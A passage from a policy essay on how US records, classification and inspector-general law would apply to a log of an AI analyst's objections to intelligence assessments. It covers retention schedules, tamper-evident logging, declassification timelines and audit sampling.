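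The guidance contains an argument for keeping more. It repeats the regulation's requirement that agency records policies make possible "a proper scrutiny by the Congress". A committee would struggle to find out why the agency wrote "likely" without seeing the objections the agency overruled. But this requirement is a duty to have adequate policies, and it does not make any particular comment a record.

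For a circulated objection, the working-files rule is the stronger authority because it is a binding regulation, while the guidance interprets the law for agencies. The guidance mostly agrees with the rule. The same regulation also directs agencies to treat material as a record when they cannot clearly determine whether it is one. For an objection that stayed in the side panel, the guidance is more persuasive if the analyst consulted the AI on her own initiative. If the agency required the check, it is unclear whether the objection is a record. The Archivist could settle this with a binding determination, which would be much better than letting each agency decide for itself after a failure.

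### What a printout leaves out

An agency might print the objection, put the page in the paper's file and delete the electronic entry. The leading case on this practice is *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*. In January 1989, as the Reagan administration left office, the journalist Scott Armstrong and others sued to stop the White House from erasing backup tapes of its e-mail. The government argued that staff could print any message that counted as a record, and that the electronic version was then only a copy.

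In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this. The printouts could omit who had received a message and when, and the judges thought these details might matter to anyone trying to learn what officials had known. They called the paper and electronic versions "kissing cousins" at most. A printout could replace the electronic record only if it included all the significant information.

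In the shipment case, a printed page reading "30 percent, one source" would likewise omit the ten runs, the draft version, the model's instructions and the time at which the branch chief opened the entry. An agency that kept only the page would lose most of what the investigator needs. Since a 2022 amendment, the regulation on the eCFR has also expressly required agencies to preserve electronic records with "appropriate metadata", meaning data that describe a record and its handling.

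Later rulings limited the effect of *Armstrong*. In 1996 the same court held that the National Security Council, whose staff had written many of the messages, was not an agency under the Act. In 1999 it upheld a general schedule that let agencies delete electronic originals once they had copied them into a proper recordkeeping system. So even when a court agrees that something is a record, a schedule may allow the agency to destroy it.

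### How an agency could lawfully destroy an objection

The National Archives issues general schedules that any agency can use without asking permission each time. The most relevant one here is *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which covers two kinds of short-lived record. Item 010 covers "transitory" records, which an agency generally needs for less than 180 days. Item 020 covers "intermediary" records, which exist to help create a later record.

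The National Archives' August guidance summarizes item 020 as follows: an agency uses an intermediary record to create a subsequent record, and can destroy the intermediary record once the subsequent one exists. A records officer who read only this summary could reasonably apply it to the shipment case and conclude that the agency could delete the objection on the day it published the assessment, because it had used the objection to prepare the assessment. Two years later, the investigator would find that the agency had followed the rules in deleting the objection.

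The schedule is much narrower. It covers an intermediary record only if the record exists for the "sole purpose" of creating a later one and is not necessary to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". Even then, the agency has to keep the record until it completes the final version or no longer needs the record for business use, whichever is later.

An objection fails the first condition because the agency also uses it to check the draft, and the log exists partly for overseers. It fails the second because, together with its disposition, it is evidence of a decision. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) explicitly excludes very similar records from item 020, namely early versions with comments that demonstrate decision-making, if the final record does not capture those comments. The published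 shipment paper, for example, does not mention the 30 percent.

The August summary did not change the schedule. The warning that these records "do not document significant decisions or actions" is still in the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), part of a records manual that the Department updated the same month. But an agency that wants to clear out its log could make either of two labels on the same FAQ page seem to fit by describing the AI analyst's review as a query and leaving out the conditions. The page's examples of intermediary records include queries on electronic systems that staff use to create a later report, and its examples of transitory records include queries for one-time reference.

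Another option comes from the guidance's appendix, which assigns certain user logs and system access logs to general schedules for running computer systems. Those schedules suit login records, but objections are better handled under a principle the Archives gives in the same document, that the kind of work product is what matters and the use of AI is secondary. An objection to an intelligence assessment therefore belongs with the assessment's other files.

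A general schedule is risky here mainly because the Archives has already approved it, so the agency's own staff can decide that an item fits and delete the records without outside review.

### Comparing the remedies

The quickest remedy is a directive from the agency's head requiring staff to record every AI objection in the log. This would settle most arguments about whether the objections are federal records, because the agency would be deliberately preserving them and using them in official business. The regulation already calls for agencies to specify which records staff must create and how to treat working files. A later head could cancel the directive, but that would not allow the agency to destroy existing entries. The directive also would not determine how long the agency must keep them.

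Under an agency-specific schedule, the agency proposes a retention period and the Archives approves it, so the agency cannot shorten the period alone. Drafting a schedule takes time, but the delay does little harm because the agency has to keep the entries until the Archives approves a schedule that covers them. An agency unsure whether item 020 covers the log should therefore leave the log unscheduled for a while rather than apply that item.

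Permanent status gives the most protection, because the agency would eventually transfer the entries to the National Archives, which would keep them indefinitely. Storage is not an obstacle, since the office in the earlier example logged 31 disagreements in March, or roughly 370 a year at that rate. But someone would have to review classified entries before they could be released, and officials might become more cautious about what they write. Permanent status would be excessive for records of ten matching runs on a routine update that nobody disputed.

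A legal hold is an instruction to stop destroying material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation. It overrides the normal retention schedule while it lasts, but somebody has to foresee the inquiry to issue the hold in time. Nobody had a reason to issue one when the agency published the shipment paper in March. A hold issued after the fibre turned up in the wind farm could save only the records that still existed after two years.

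A sensible arrangement would start with the directive and a specific schedule, give permanent status to the most important entries, and use holds for inquiries that are already expected.

### A model retention rule

The proposed rule might read as follows. *The agency shall log every review by an AI analyst when it takes place, including reviews that end in agreement. Every entry is a federal record. No one may destroy an entry under General Records Schedule 5.2 or under a schedule for system logs. The retention periods below apply unless a legal hold requires a longer one.* The Archives would have to approve the periods.

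| Material | Keep for | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to an NIE, to an assessment that the agency later retracts or substantively revises, or to one that becomes the subject of an inquiry | Permanently | – |
| Other objections, with the disposition, the draft, every run and the source tests | 15 years | The last publication of the disputed judgment, or the day the agency drops the draft |
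| Agreements: the judgment, draft version, probability and disposition | 15 years | The same |
| Full model output behind an agreement | 3 years | The same |
| Source reports listed in an entry | At least as long as the entry | – |
| Hashes, checkpoints and records of deletion | Permanently | – |

Fifteen years is a judgment call. The oldest paper the CIA released from its 2026 review was eleven years old, so under a ten-year rule any objections to it would already be gone. The period starts at the *last* publication because agencies reuse claims, and an objection is most useful when somebody repeats the judgment it disputed. The Niger uranium claim, for example, came back months after the CIA had asked the White House to drop it.

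The agency keeps agreements as long as objections because anyone who scores the AI analyst needs both. It can destroy the full output behind the agreements sooner, once inspectors have had time to compare a sample with the log. The source reports need a separate entry in the retention schedule because other schedules probably govern them. If the agency kept the objection for 15 years but destroyed the report on the turbine orders after five, an investigator could read the AI analyst's reason for objecting but not check it.

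The table does not include the model. The Archives considers commercial AI software a likely non-record if the agency has not significantly modified it, so the Act would probably not require the agency to preserve the version that produced the objection. The software would be a record if the agency or its contractor had altered it enough to make the code unique.

### Whether any law requires the log

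No statute or regulation specifically requires an agency to log its AI analysts' disagreements. The National Archives points out that the Federal Records Act does require agencies to make records with "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, and the regulation extends this to substantive decisions that officials reach orally or electronically. These rules support recording why the branch chief overruled the 30 percent, but they probably don't require the agency to ask an AI system for its view or to record every answer separately.

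The law is also vague on tampering. The regulation on the eCFR requires that access to electronic records minimize "the risk of unauthorized additions, deletions, or alterations". A hash tree with outside witnesses would meet that standard well, but a password and a backup arguably would too.

Section 703 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill, comes closest to a logging rule for AI. It would have the Director of National Intelligence issue policy guidance on "agentic" AI systems. In writing the guidance, the Director would have to consider several controls, including policies and procedures to log the actions these systems take on intelligence information, with the associated inputs, but would not have to require logging. The Director would issue the guidance only after a review of how agencies control these systems' access to information, for which the bill allows a year.

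A larger problem is that the definition of an agentic system seems to exclude an AI analyst that reads a draft and answers "30 percent". Under the definition, an agentic system chooses its own actions towards an objective and can carry them out directly on information systems or data. The Senate Intelligence Committee expressly excludes any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output" for a human to act on.

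An AI analyst that searches for reports by itself or edits drafts in the agency's software might count as agentic, because it does more than advise. But the bill still focuses on logging what the system did to information. The log might show that the AI analyst opened eleven reports and changed a paragraph, but not that it disagreed with the key judgment. The drafters reasonably worried about software that acts without permission, but advice that an official overrules can matter just as much after a failure.

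Another clause in section 703 comes closer. It would have the intelligence community's chief AI officer study whether agencies should identify intelligence information that AI has generated or materially modified, and what methods they would need to preserve it "throughout the intelligence lifecycle". The 30 percent may well be such information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill describes this as a review of labelling policies, so the study might go no further than tagging AI-written text. There might also be no one to run it, because the post does not exist in statute and it is unclear whether anyone fills it today, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

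The House version of the bill would write the position of chief AI officer into law, but Federal News Network's summary mentions no duty to log AI output. The Senate bill was still pending at its latest recorded step, and the committee's August report announces no change to section 703. The annual defence bill included last year's intelligence act and could include this one too, but the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only the House's documents and no final text. Congress could still add "advisory output" to the logging clause.

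### Logs that a vendor holds

If a company hosts the AI analyst, the only full log may be on the company's servers. The National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily received information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains. The agency has received it if it downloads the information or captures it in its own system, and also uses it officially. Under this advice, an agency could leave all the objections with the vendor and keep no records of them.

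The regulation on contractors supports the opposite conclusion. All data that a contractor creates for government use are federal records if the contractor delivers them or they fall "under the legal control of" the government. Contractors that perform agency functions must create and keep records of that work, and the contract must specify that the government owns the necessary records and will receive them. The contract should also call for background data that may be useful again. A vendor might reply that it sells software and performs no agency function. That is plausible for a chat service but much less so for a system that reviews every draft assessment.

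So the matter depends largely on the contract. It should give the government ownership of the prompts, outputs, run logs and settings, and require the vendor to deliver each entry to the agency's log when the AI analyst makes it. It should forbid the vendor from deleting anything until the agency confirms receipt. It should also include enough technical documentation for someone to read the entries after the vendor's software changes. If the vendor keeps its own classified entries, the regulation also requires the agency to ensure that the vendor has authority to do so.

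The company running the AI analyst should deliver the log while its contract is still in force. FedScoop reported that three widely used government deals, for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, were due to expire at the end of September 2026, although officials had hinted at extensions. Those deals were not specific to intelligence work, but they show how short such arrangements can be. If the log must be kept for 15 years, an investigator could easily find that the company no longer has a contract or no longer exists.

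### When an agency destroys the material anyway

In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes of the 2002 interrogations of two detainees, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The public learned of this from The New York Times in December 2007. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, said its written reporting had been complete enough to make the tapes unnecessary.

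This is close to the argument for destroying an intermediary record, which is that the tapes had served their purpose once the reports existed. The argument is weak because nobody can now check what the CIA's inspector general concluded after watching the tapes in 2003. He found that interrogators had used waterboarding differently from how Justice Department lawyers described it when they approved it. The National Archives' 2023 FAQ page allows agencies to treat meeting recordings as intermediary once they have fully transcribed them, but specifically excludes interrogations.

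The National Archives asked the CIA to account for a possible unauthorized destruction of federal records. A special prosecutor, John Durham, investigated for almost three years, and in November 2010 the Justice Department announced it would bring no charges over the destruction. In 2011 a federal judge hearing a freedom-of-information case declined to hold the CIA in contempt but ordered it to pay the other side's legal costs. The agency's deputy director later reprimanded Rodriguez, who had already retired. No court decided whether the tapes were federal records.

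An agency that deleted AI analysts' objections would have a better defence than the CIA had, because it could point to the August guidance and item 020, and it might sincerely believe it had deleted only an audit trail. This is the best reason to settle the log's status in writing before the first entry.

Section 3106 of the Federal Records Act requires the head of an agency to notify the Archivist of any actual or threatened unlawful "alteration, corruption, deletion, erasure, or other destruction" of records (govinfo, *Unlawful removal, destruction of records*). With the Archivist's help, the agency head must also start action through the Attorney General to recover unlawfully removed records. If the agency head does not act within a reasonable time, or appears to be involved in the unlawful act, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must notify Congress (FindLaw, *Unlawful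 removal, destruction of records*, 2024).

Outsiders can do little when an official breaks recordkeeping rules. In an earlier *Armstrong* ruling, from 1991, the appeals court held that private groups could challenge an agency's recordkeeping rules and could sue if the agency head or the Archivist failed to seek the Attorney General's help, but could not sue directly to stop an official from breaking the rules. Records can also be recovered only if they still exist.

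All this depends on the Archivist finding out, and the destruction of the tapes did not become public for two years. In a tamper-evident log, a failed consistency proof, or a hash whose text is missing with no record of deletion, would give the agency head something definite to report. If the National Archives were one of the log's witnesses, it would see a failed consistency proof at the next checkpoint without relying on the agency head to report it.

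## Classifying the log

A witness can check that the log is unchanged without reading it, but an investigator has to read the entries, and she may do so only if their classification allows it. Even if every consistency proof passes, too high a classification can hide the shipment objection almost as well as deleting it would.

Most classification rules come from the President. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still appears to be in force. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee based its declassification instructions on that order "or any successor order", and no successor is publicly known. A President could replace the order at any time without asking Congress.

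### Who sets the marking

In original classification, an authorized official decides for the first time that information needs protection. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level is "Confidential" if disclosure could damage national security, "Secret" if the damage could be serious and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave.

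Derivative classification is far more common than original classification. Anyone who quotes or summarizes classified material carries its markings into the new document. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

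An AI analyst's objection would nearly always be classified derivatively, because it draws on reports that already have markings. The order requires the person who applies a derivative marking to be identifiable, to list the sources and to carry forward the longest period of secrecy among them. An AI system is not a person, so a named human has to be responsible for the marking. Nobody could mark 4,260 runs a month by hand. Software could do it using a classification guide, in which an authorized official sets out what is classified and at what level, but the order does not address automated marking.

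To read a classified entry, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know". For the most sensitive material, agencies set up compartments, which only a small group of approved readers can access. The order calls these special access programs and allows them only where the ordinary rules are not enough. Two people with Top Secret clearances may therefore be unable to read each other's reports.

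The order also requires portion marking, which shows the classification level of each part of a document. In the shipment entry, the time might be unclassified, the probability Secret and one source compartmented. If each field has its own salted hash, the agency can show a reader only the parts she is cleared for.

### How a Secret objection becomes a compartmented one

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency's chief AI officer to determine whether an AI system has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it does not, the agency classifies the system's output as it would comparable human work. If it does, the output takes the highest classification level and the strictest controls that apply to any of that data. Staff may use a different marking if "established classification guidance"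 warrants it.

Suppose the draft and all eleven reports in the shipment case are Secret. While searching, the AI analyst opens a twelfth report, an intercept about a different buyer from a Top Secret compartment, and finds it irrelevant. The default rule still places the analyst's objection in that compartment, because the analyst could repeat what it read. A human who had read the same twelve reports could have written "only one source ties the buyer to the missile programme" in a Secret comment.

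The branch chief might not have access to the compartment, in which case he could not have opened the entry at 15:20, and the log would show an objection that nobody answered because the responsible official was not allowed to read it. If he has access, his reply that "30 percent is too low" repeats the model's figure and would probably need the same marking.

The directive does not define exposure. It could mean only the reports the model opened for this review, or it could include everything in its training data. On the broader reading, an agency that trained its AI analyst on compartmented reports would have to put every later objection in those compartments by default. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026), in its notice on AI, distinguishes "open" systems, which learn from use, from "closed" ones, which stay fixed until someone modifies them.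 A closed system should at least not carry reports from one review into the next. But ISOO also associates closed systems with consistent output for identical inputs, and a language model that gives 25 percent on one run and 35 percent on another does not fit that description neatly.

The simplest remedy is to write the guidance before the log opens. Under that guidance, an objection could take the same marking as the draft and the reports it relies on, unless its text reveals something more sensitive. A trained reviewer could check the markings on the 31 disagreements in March and leave the 167 agreements at the default level.

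An agency can also have the model repeat the review using only the eleven Secret reports. If the model has no compartmented training data and again answers 30 percent, the agency has a Secret version of the objection and evidence that the intercept made no difference. Keeping a separate AI analyst for each level would avoid the problem, but the Secret analyst would sometimes object only because it lacked a report that the human had seen, and the human could not explain this in a Secret reply.

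ODNI issued the directive in January 2025 and later removed its references to diversity programmes without changing the classification rules. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the national security memorandum that parts of the directive rely on (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Those parts concern risk management and impact assessments, so the rule on output probably still stands, and a July 2026 copy of ODNI's list still includes the directive.

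### When harmless entries add up

Directive 505 also tells agencies to consider classification by compilation. Under section 1.7(e) of the order, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the ordinary standard for classification.

A single entry such as "March, missile proliferation, objection rejected" may be harmless, but a year of such entries could show which countries' missile programmes the agency watches and where its AI analysts repeatedly object that the evidence is thin. A foreign government that saw nine objections about its programme in one month might guess that the agency depended on a single source there and start looking for it. This is a good reason to protect a list of objections more carefully than a list of published titles.

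But an agency that wants to withhold everything can also use compilation to justify it. The order's definition covers only unclassified items, so it does not by itself raise a collection of Secret entries to Top Secret. An original classification authority would have to decide that disclosing the whole collection could cause exceptionally grave damage. The agency should make that decision once, in writing, and state how many entries or which combination of fields creates that risk. It could then publish an annual total without revisiting the decision.

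### Classifying to hide a mistake

Section 1.7(a) forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal "violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". The White House's 1982 classification order contained much the same ban. An official would violate Section 1.7(a) if, after the news about the wind farm, they moved the shipment objection into a compartment to spare the agency embarrassment.

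Proving that motive would be hard. The official could point to the Secret reports behind the objection and argue that he was protecting a source. If an objection to an intelligence assessment turns out to be right, the entry will often be both embarrassing and properly classified. Directive 505 makes intent even harder to prove because the highest marking is the default, so an official who wants few people to see an objection can leave the marking unchanged.

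The log can supply some evidence. If every marking, and every later change to one, is a separate entry with a name and a reason, an inspector can see that somebody raised the classification level the week after the news broke. She can also compare objections with agreements. If both draw on the same kinds of reports, but the agency puts 60 percent of objections and only 10 percent of agreements in compartments, it needs to explain the difference.

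Under the order, authorized holders, meaning people with lawful access, are "encouraged and expected" to challenge markings they believe are wrong. A challenger can argue, without addressing motive, that the text does not meet the standard or that the level is too high, since the order directs officials to choose the lower level when there is significant doubt. The agency must offer review by an impartial official or panel and protect the challenger from retribution.

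If she loses, she can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. It has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the National Security Advisor's office, and the CIA can add a voting member when a case involves its information. An agency head who loses can appeal to the President, and the entry stays classified during that appeal. The director of ISOO can also require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, subject to the same appeal.

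This procedure is weak because only people with access can use it. Smaller compartments have fewer potential challengers, and most of them are colleagues of the person who chose the marking. Officials who wrongly classify information, even through negligence, can face penalties up to dismissal. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the damage standard is so subjective that agencies disagree over the same document. The institute proposes cash awards for employees whose challenges succeed.

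### Three designs

Once an agency has settled its markings, it must decide how many logs to keep. The designs below are proposals, and each gives an administrator different opportunities to hide an objection.

| Design | Who can read it | What volume or timing reveals | What an administrator could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One log at the highest level | People cleared for every compartment in it | Little, unless checkpoints with the log's size go to a lower network | An unanswered objection, by refusing access to people who would notice it |
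| Separate logs by level, with shared checkpoints | Each reader sees the logs she is cleared for | The number of compartments, and sudden activity in one of them | An objection placed in a log that nobody inspects |
| Full log with a less classified index | A few people read the log; many more read the index | Topics under dispute, and which paper an objection concerned | A misleading topic or disposition, or a missing line |

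A single log is easiest to build and witness. Software on the Secret network can send entries up through a one-way link, but the analysts there cannot read what it sent. An inspector without access to one of the compartments may be shut out of the whole log, or have to rely on the agency to extract the parts she is allowed to see.

If the logs are separate, the agency hashes all their roots together and the witnesses sign the result. A reader of the Secret log can use a few hashes to prove that her log is included under the shared root, without seeing the others. But the number of roots could reveal the number of compartments, and the existence of a compartment is sometimes classified. The agency could reserve a fixed number of places in the checkpoint and fill the unused ones with random values.

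A log's growth is harder to hide. If the log for one compartment normally gains five entries a day and suddenly gains fifty, anyone who sees its checkpoints will know that something has happened. The log's size has to stay visible because witnesses need it to check consistency proofs. It is better to add dummy entries so that every log grows at the same rate. At ten entries an hour, a log would gain 7,440 in March. If one log held all 198 reviews and 31 separate dispositions from the earlier example, 229 of those entries would be real and 7,211 would be dummies. If more than ten real entries arrived in an hour, the excess would have to wait until the next hour.

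An administrator cannot later pass off a real objection as a dummy, because the hash fixes the text of every entry. An inspector cleared for that log can have software open all 7,211 dummies and check that each contains only the agreed dummy text. If the administrator has destroyed the text and salt of one, the inspector should treat it as a missing entry.

Misplaced entries are a more serious problem. If the shipment objection moves to a compartmented log, the software could leave a short notice in the Secret log containing the hash of the full entry. The branch chief would know that an objection existed and could ask someone with access to deal with it. But every reader of the Secret log would also learn from the notice that a compartment may hold something relevant to the shipment, so the agency could not use a notice where that fact is sensitive.

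An index avoids some of this and is consistent with the order, which directs classifiers to produce versions at the lowest classification level possible "whenever practicable". The line for the shipment might read "March, missile proliferation, rejected with reason". It should leave out the exact time, 10:42 on 4 March, because a reader could match it to a particular paper. The AI analyst should not write the line, because Directive 505 might then raise the index's classification to that of the full log. Instead, the date can come from the server, the disposition from the branch chief and the topic from a fixed list.

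If these three fields are part of the original entry, each with its own salt, a reader of the index can check them against the signed root. The number of lines should match the number of reviews in the log, so a missing line would show. But someone who can read the full entries has to compare a sample with the index to catch a wrong topic, or a disposition that reads "rejected with reason" when the only reason given was "noted".

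The full log with an index is probably the best starting point, because it lets many more people find out that an objection exists and ask to see it. Agencies with many compartments will also need separate logs and could build one index over all of them. Either way, some topics will be too sensitive to list, and the index should count those entries without describing them.

### What the public could see, and when

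If the agency made the shipment entry in March 2027 and the entry is permanent, the order declassifies it automatically on 31 December 2052, the end of the year 25 years after its creation. Agency heads can exempt specific information, for example if it would reveal a human source, damage relations with a foreign government or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Exempt records can usually stay classified for up to 50 years. The limit is 75 years for the identity of a human source or key design concepts of such weapons, and the appeals panel can approve longer. The name of the one source on the missile link might stay secret until at least 2102, but the agency could release the 30 percent and the branch chief's reply in 2052.

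How the agency files its records can delay declassification by up to ten years. The order allows agencies to treat related records spanning up to a decade as one block, and to wait until the newest record in the block is 25 years old. An agency that files its log in ten-year blocks could keep the March 2027 entry classified until the end of 2062. Filing the log by year would avoid this delay.

Automatic declassification applies only to permanent records. The shipment entry would qualify under the retention rule proposed earlier because its assessment became the subject of an inquiry. But the agency would destroy most other objections after 15 years, often while they were still classified. Historians would have the objections to estimates and failed assessments, but too few ordinary cases to work out how often the AI analyst was right. To prevent this, the agency could permanently keep a table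 of probabilities, dispositions and outcomes, without the topics.

The entry may also contain information from several agencies, each of which can review its own part. Once the National Declassification Center refers a record to an agency, the agency has a year to decide before its part is automatically declassified. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, these referrals delay many releases for decades. AI may speed up some of this work. The Senate Intelligence Committee supports the CIA's use of AI to review the records of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. Those records become eligible for release from October 2026.

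Under the order, members of the public can request a declassification review sooner and appeal a refusal to the panel, but they have to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. That is difficult for a log entry they have never heard of. A public index would help, even if it listed only months and numbers.

The other route is a Freedom of Information Act request, which an agency could refuse on several grounds. One is Exemption 1, which covers classified information only if it is "in fact properly classified" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*, quoting the statute). A requester can therefore challenge the classification in court, although judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

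The CIA and some other agencies can also exempt certain operational files, which mainly document how they collect intelligence, from search. The order's review procedure does not cover these files either. For the files that Congress protects at ODNI, the U.S. Code (2014) lets requesters sue if they believe the office has misused the exemption. A log of objections to finished papers does not document collection, so an agency should not store it with operational files. Storing it there would shield it from most public requests without anyone having to justify its classification markings.

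Even an unclassified objection could fall under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects deliberative material such as advice that officials consider before a decision. The exemption is well suited to an objection that the branch chief rejected before publication, but less so to one that the AI analyst made afterward. It exists partly so that officials can give candid advice without fear that it will become public. A requester could argue that this reason does not apply to software, but that argument would not cover the branch chief's reply. Since 2016 the Act has barred agencies from using the deliberative privilege to withhold records that are 25 years old or more.

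An unclassified index might not be public either. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed letting the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress agreed, the secretary could withhold the index of an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, while an equivalent index at the CIA remained open to requests.

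If the public sees an entry early, it will most likely be because a senior official chose to release it, as the White House did with the Iraq dissents in 2003. The order lets the Director of National Intelligence declassify intelligence after consulting the agency it came from. In July 2026 President Trump said Pulte, then the acting director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that it has historically not received timely notice of such decisions, and section 307 of its bill would require the director to notify both intelligence committees and the Archivist.

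An official with that power could release only the objections that make the agency, or its critics, look foolish. Inclusion proofs would show that the released entries were genuine, and the log's size, minus the released entries and any dummies, would show how many were withheld.

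## Giving inspectors general access

An inspector general can read a classified objection without waiting for an official to release it. Access is easier for some inspectors general than for others, because several oversee the intelligence agencies under different laws.

### What the statutes allow

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community works inside ODNI and covers the programmes the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, this official has direct access to all records related to those programmes and may question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. Classification level or "compartmentation" alone does not justify refusing access, so the agency could not withhold the shipment objection from the inspector just because someone had moved it into a compartment.

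The CIA has its own inspector general, and the U.S. Code grants that office similar access to the agency's records and staff. The provision has no equivalent sentence about compartments, but "all records" at the CIA can hardly mean only the less secret ones, so the CIA would have a weak argument that Congress left compartments out on purpose.

Both inspectors can subpoena a company but not a government agency, so they have a stronger legal tool against a vendor that holds the AI analyst's log than against the agency that uses the analyst. If an inspector has tried every other way to get significant documents from an agency and failed, the inspector must report to the congressional intelligence committees. Each inspector's twice-yearly report must also address whether the office had "full and direct access" to the information it needed.

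The Inspector General Act, in title 5 of the US Code, covers most of the other agencies. It gives each inspector general access to all records available to their agency that relate to its programmes. The Defense Department's inspector general has jurisdiction over the military intelligence agencies, some of which also have their own inspectors general. The Justice Department's inspector general has jurisdiction over the FBI.

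The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's director may each forbid their inspector general to begin or finish an inquiry if they decide this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". They must send the intelligence committees their reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may send comments. The Defense Secretary has a similar power over inquiries that need access to intelligence matters, and if the Secretary uses it, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress. At the Department of Homeland Security, audits that require sensitive intelligence are under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control", according to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*.

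A director could not use this power in secret, but these statutes would not let the inspector or the committees overrule the decision. If the inquiry resumed, the witnesses' checkpoints would show whether anyone had changed the log's entries in the meantime.

### The audit clause in Directive 505

ODNI's Directive 505 requires each agency's AI, including the associated hardware, software and data, to be "auditable for performance and compliance with relevant guidance". The agency must audit it periodically, and the results must be "reviewable and verifiable by IC element personnel". The clause does not mention inspectors general.

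Some inspectors general may qualify anyway. The CIA inspector general's office is part of the CIA and the community-wide one is part of ODNI, and both agencies are elements of the intelligence community. The Defense Department as a whole is not an element, so its inspector general fits the wording less well. In any case, a directive cannot take away access that a statute grants.

The clause is weaker on which records the agency must keep. An agency could test its AI analyst on 500 old questions, record the percentage it got right and call that an audit, without saving a single objection to a live draft. The inspector would then have the right to see every record, but none would be about the shipment.

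Congress has since added a duty that an inspector could enforce more easily. Section 6602 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI, including its efficacy, transparency and accountability. Scoring the AI analyst's probabilities against outcomes would be a natural way to do this, and it requires a log. ODNI could close the remaining gap by naming inspectors general in the audit clause and extending the clause to individual objections.

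### Who can start an inquiry

An inspector general can open an inquiry without a complaint. The intelligence community's inspector general may open any investigation that seems "necessary or desirable", and may act on information from "any person" about broken rules, mismanagement or abuse of authority.

A complaint about an "urgent concern" has more force because it can reach Congress on a deadline. The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security, but not differences of opinion about public policy. It also covers lying to Congress, wilfully withholding a material fact from it, and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern.

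The shipment objection would probably not qualify, because one overruled estimate is hardly a flagrant problem, even though whether the carbon fibre is meant for missiles is a question of fact and not of policy. Deleting the objection after the news about the wind farm could well qualify, as could telling a committee that nobody had questioned the assessment.

Only employees and contractors' employees can use this procedure, though the current wording, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, also includes former employees whose complaint concerns their time in the job. The complaint should be in writing, but the inspector must write it down if the employee cannot. Once the employee confirms that he intends to go to Congress, the inspector has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the Director, who has seven days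 to forward it to the committees. If the inspector does not find it credible, the employee can approach the committees himself after giving the Director a statement of the complaint and following the Director's security instructions.

Until December 2024, the 14 days began when the inspector received the complaint. An employee who files a complaint but never confirms his intention may now wait indefinitely. Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency* lists the same change for the CIA. ODNI's undated *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the older rule, so an employee who relied on it could misjudge the deadline.

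Another 2024 change to the law would help with compartmented entries. Someone who gives the inspector general classified information without holding the right clearance is now treated as making an authorized disclosure, as long as they follow the security procedures. A Secret-cleared analyst who came across a misplaced objection could therefore report it without breaking her nondisclosure agreement.

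An AI analyst is not an employee, so somebody has to report its objection to the inspector. In the shipment case, it is hard to see who would. The human analyst wrote "likely", the branch chief agreed with her, and both thought the AI was wrong. An engineer at the company that supplies the model might notice entries disappearing and could complain as a contractor's employee, but he would have no reason to read the entries on carbon fibre.

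The alternative is a standing rule that sends certain entries to the inspector automatically. These notices would not be urgent-concern complaints, so no deadline would apply and the committees might not hear of them. The inspector would decide whether to act on them.

### Request, sampling or automatic notice

Access on request takes the agency the least work. The inspector asks for entries when she has a reason to, perhaps a few times a year. But she has to know that an objection exists before she can ask for it, and by asking she shows the agency what interests her. Two years after the shipment this would be enough, because the wind farm would have given her a reason to ask. It would do little to catch a problem that had not yet caused a public failure.

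Under periodic sampling, she would check some entries every month whether or not anyone had complained. The main danger is an objection that somebody has logged as an agreement, so agreements need checking too. If five of the 167 agreements in March were really objections and she drew 20 agreements at random, she would have a 48 percent chance of finding at least one. If the numbers were the same every month, her chance over three months would be 86 percent. If only one agreement were false, her chance of finding it in one month would be 12 percent.

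She should choose the entries only after the witnesses have received the month's last checkpoint, so that nobody can alter them first. The work would be manageable at 51 entries a month (20 agreements and all 31 disagreements), but an agency with many such offices would need to sample the disagreements as well.

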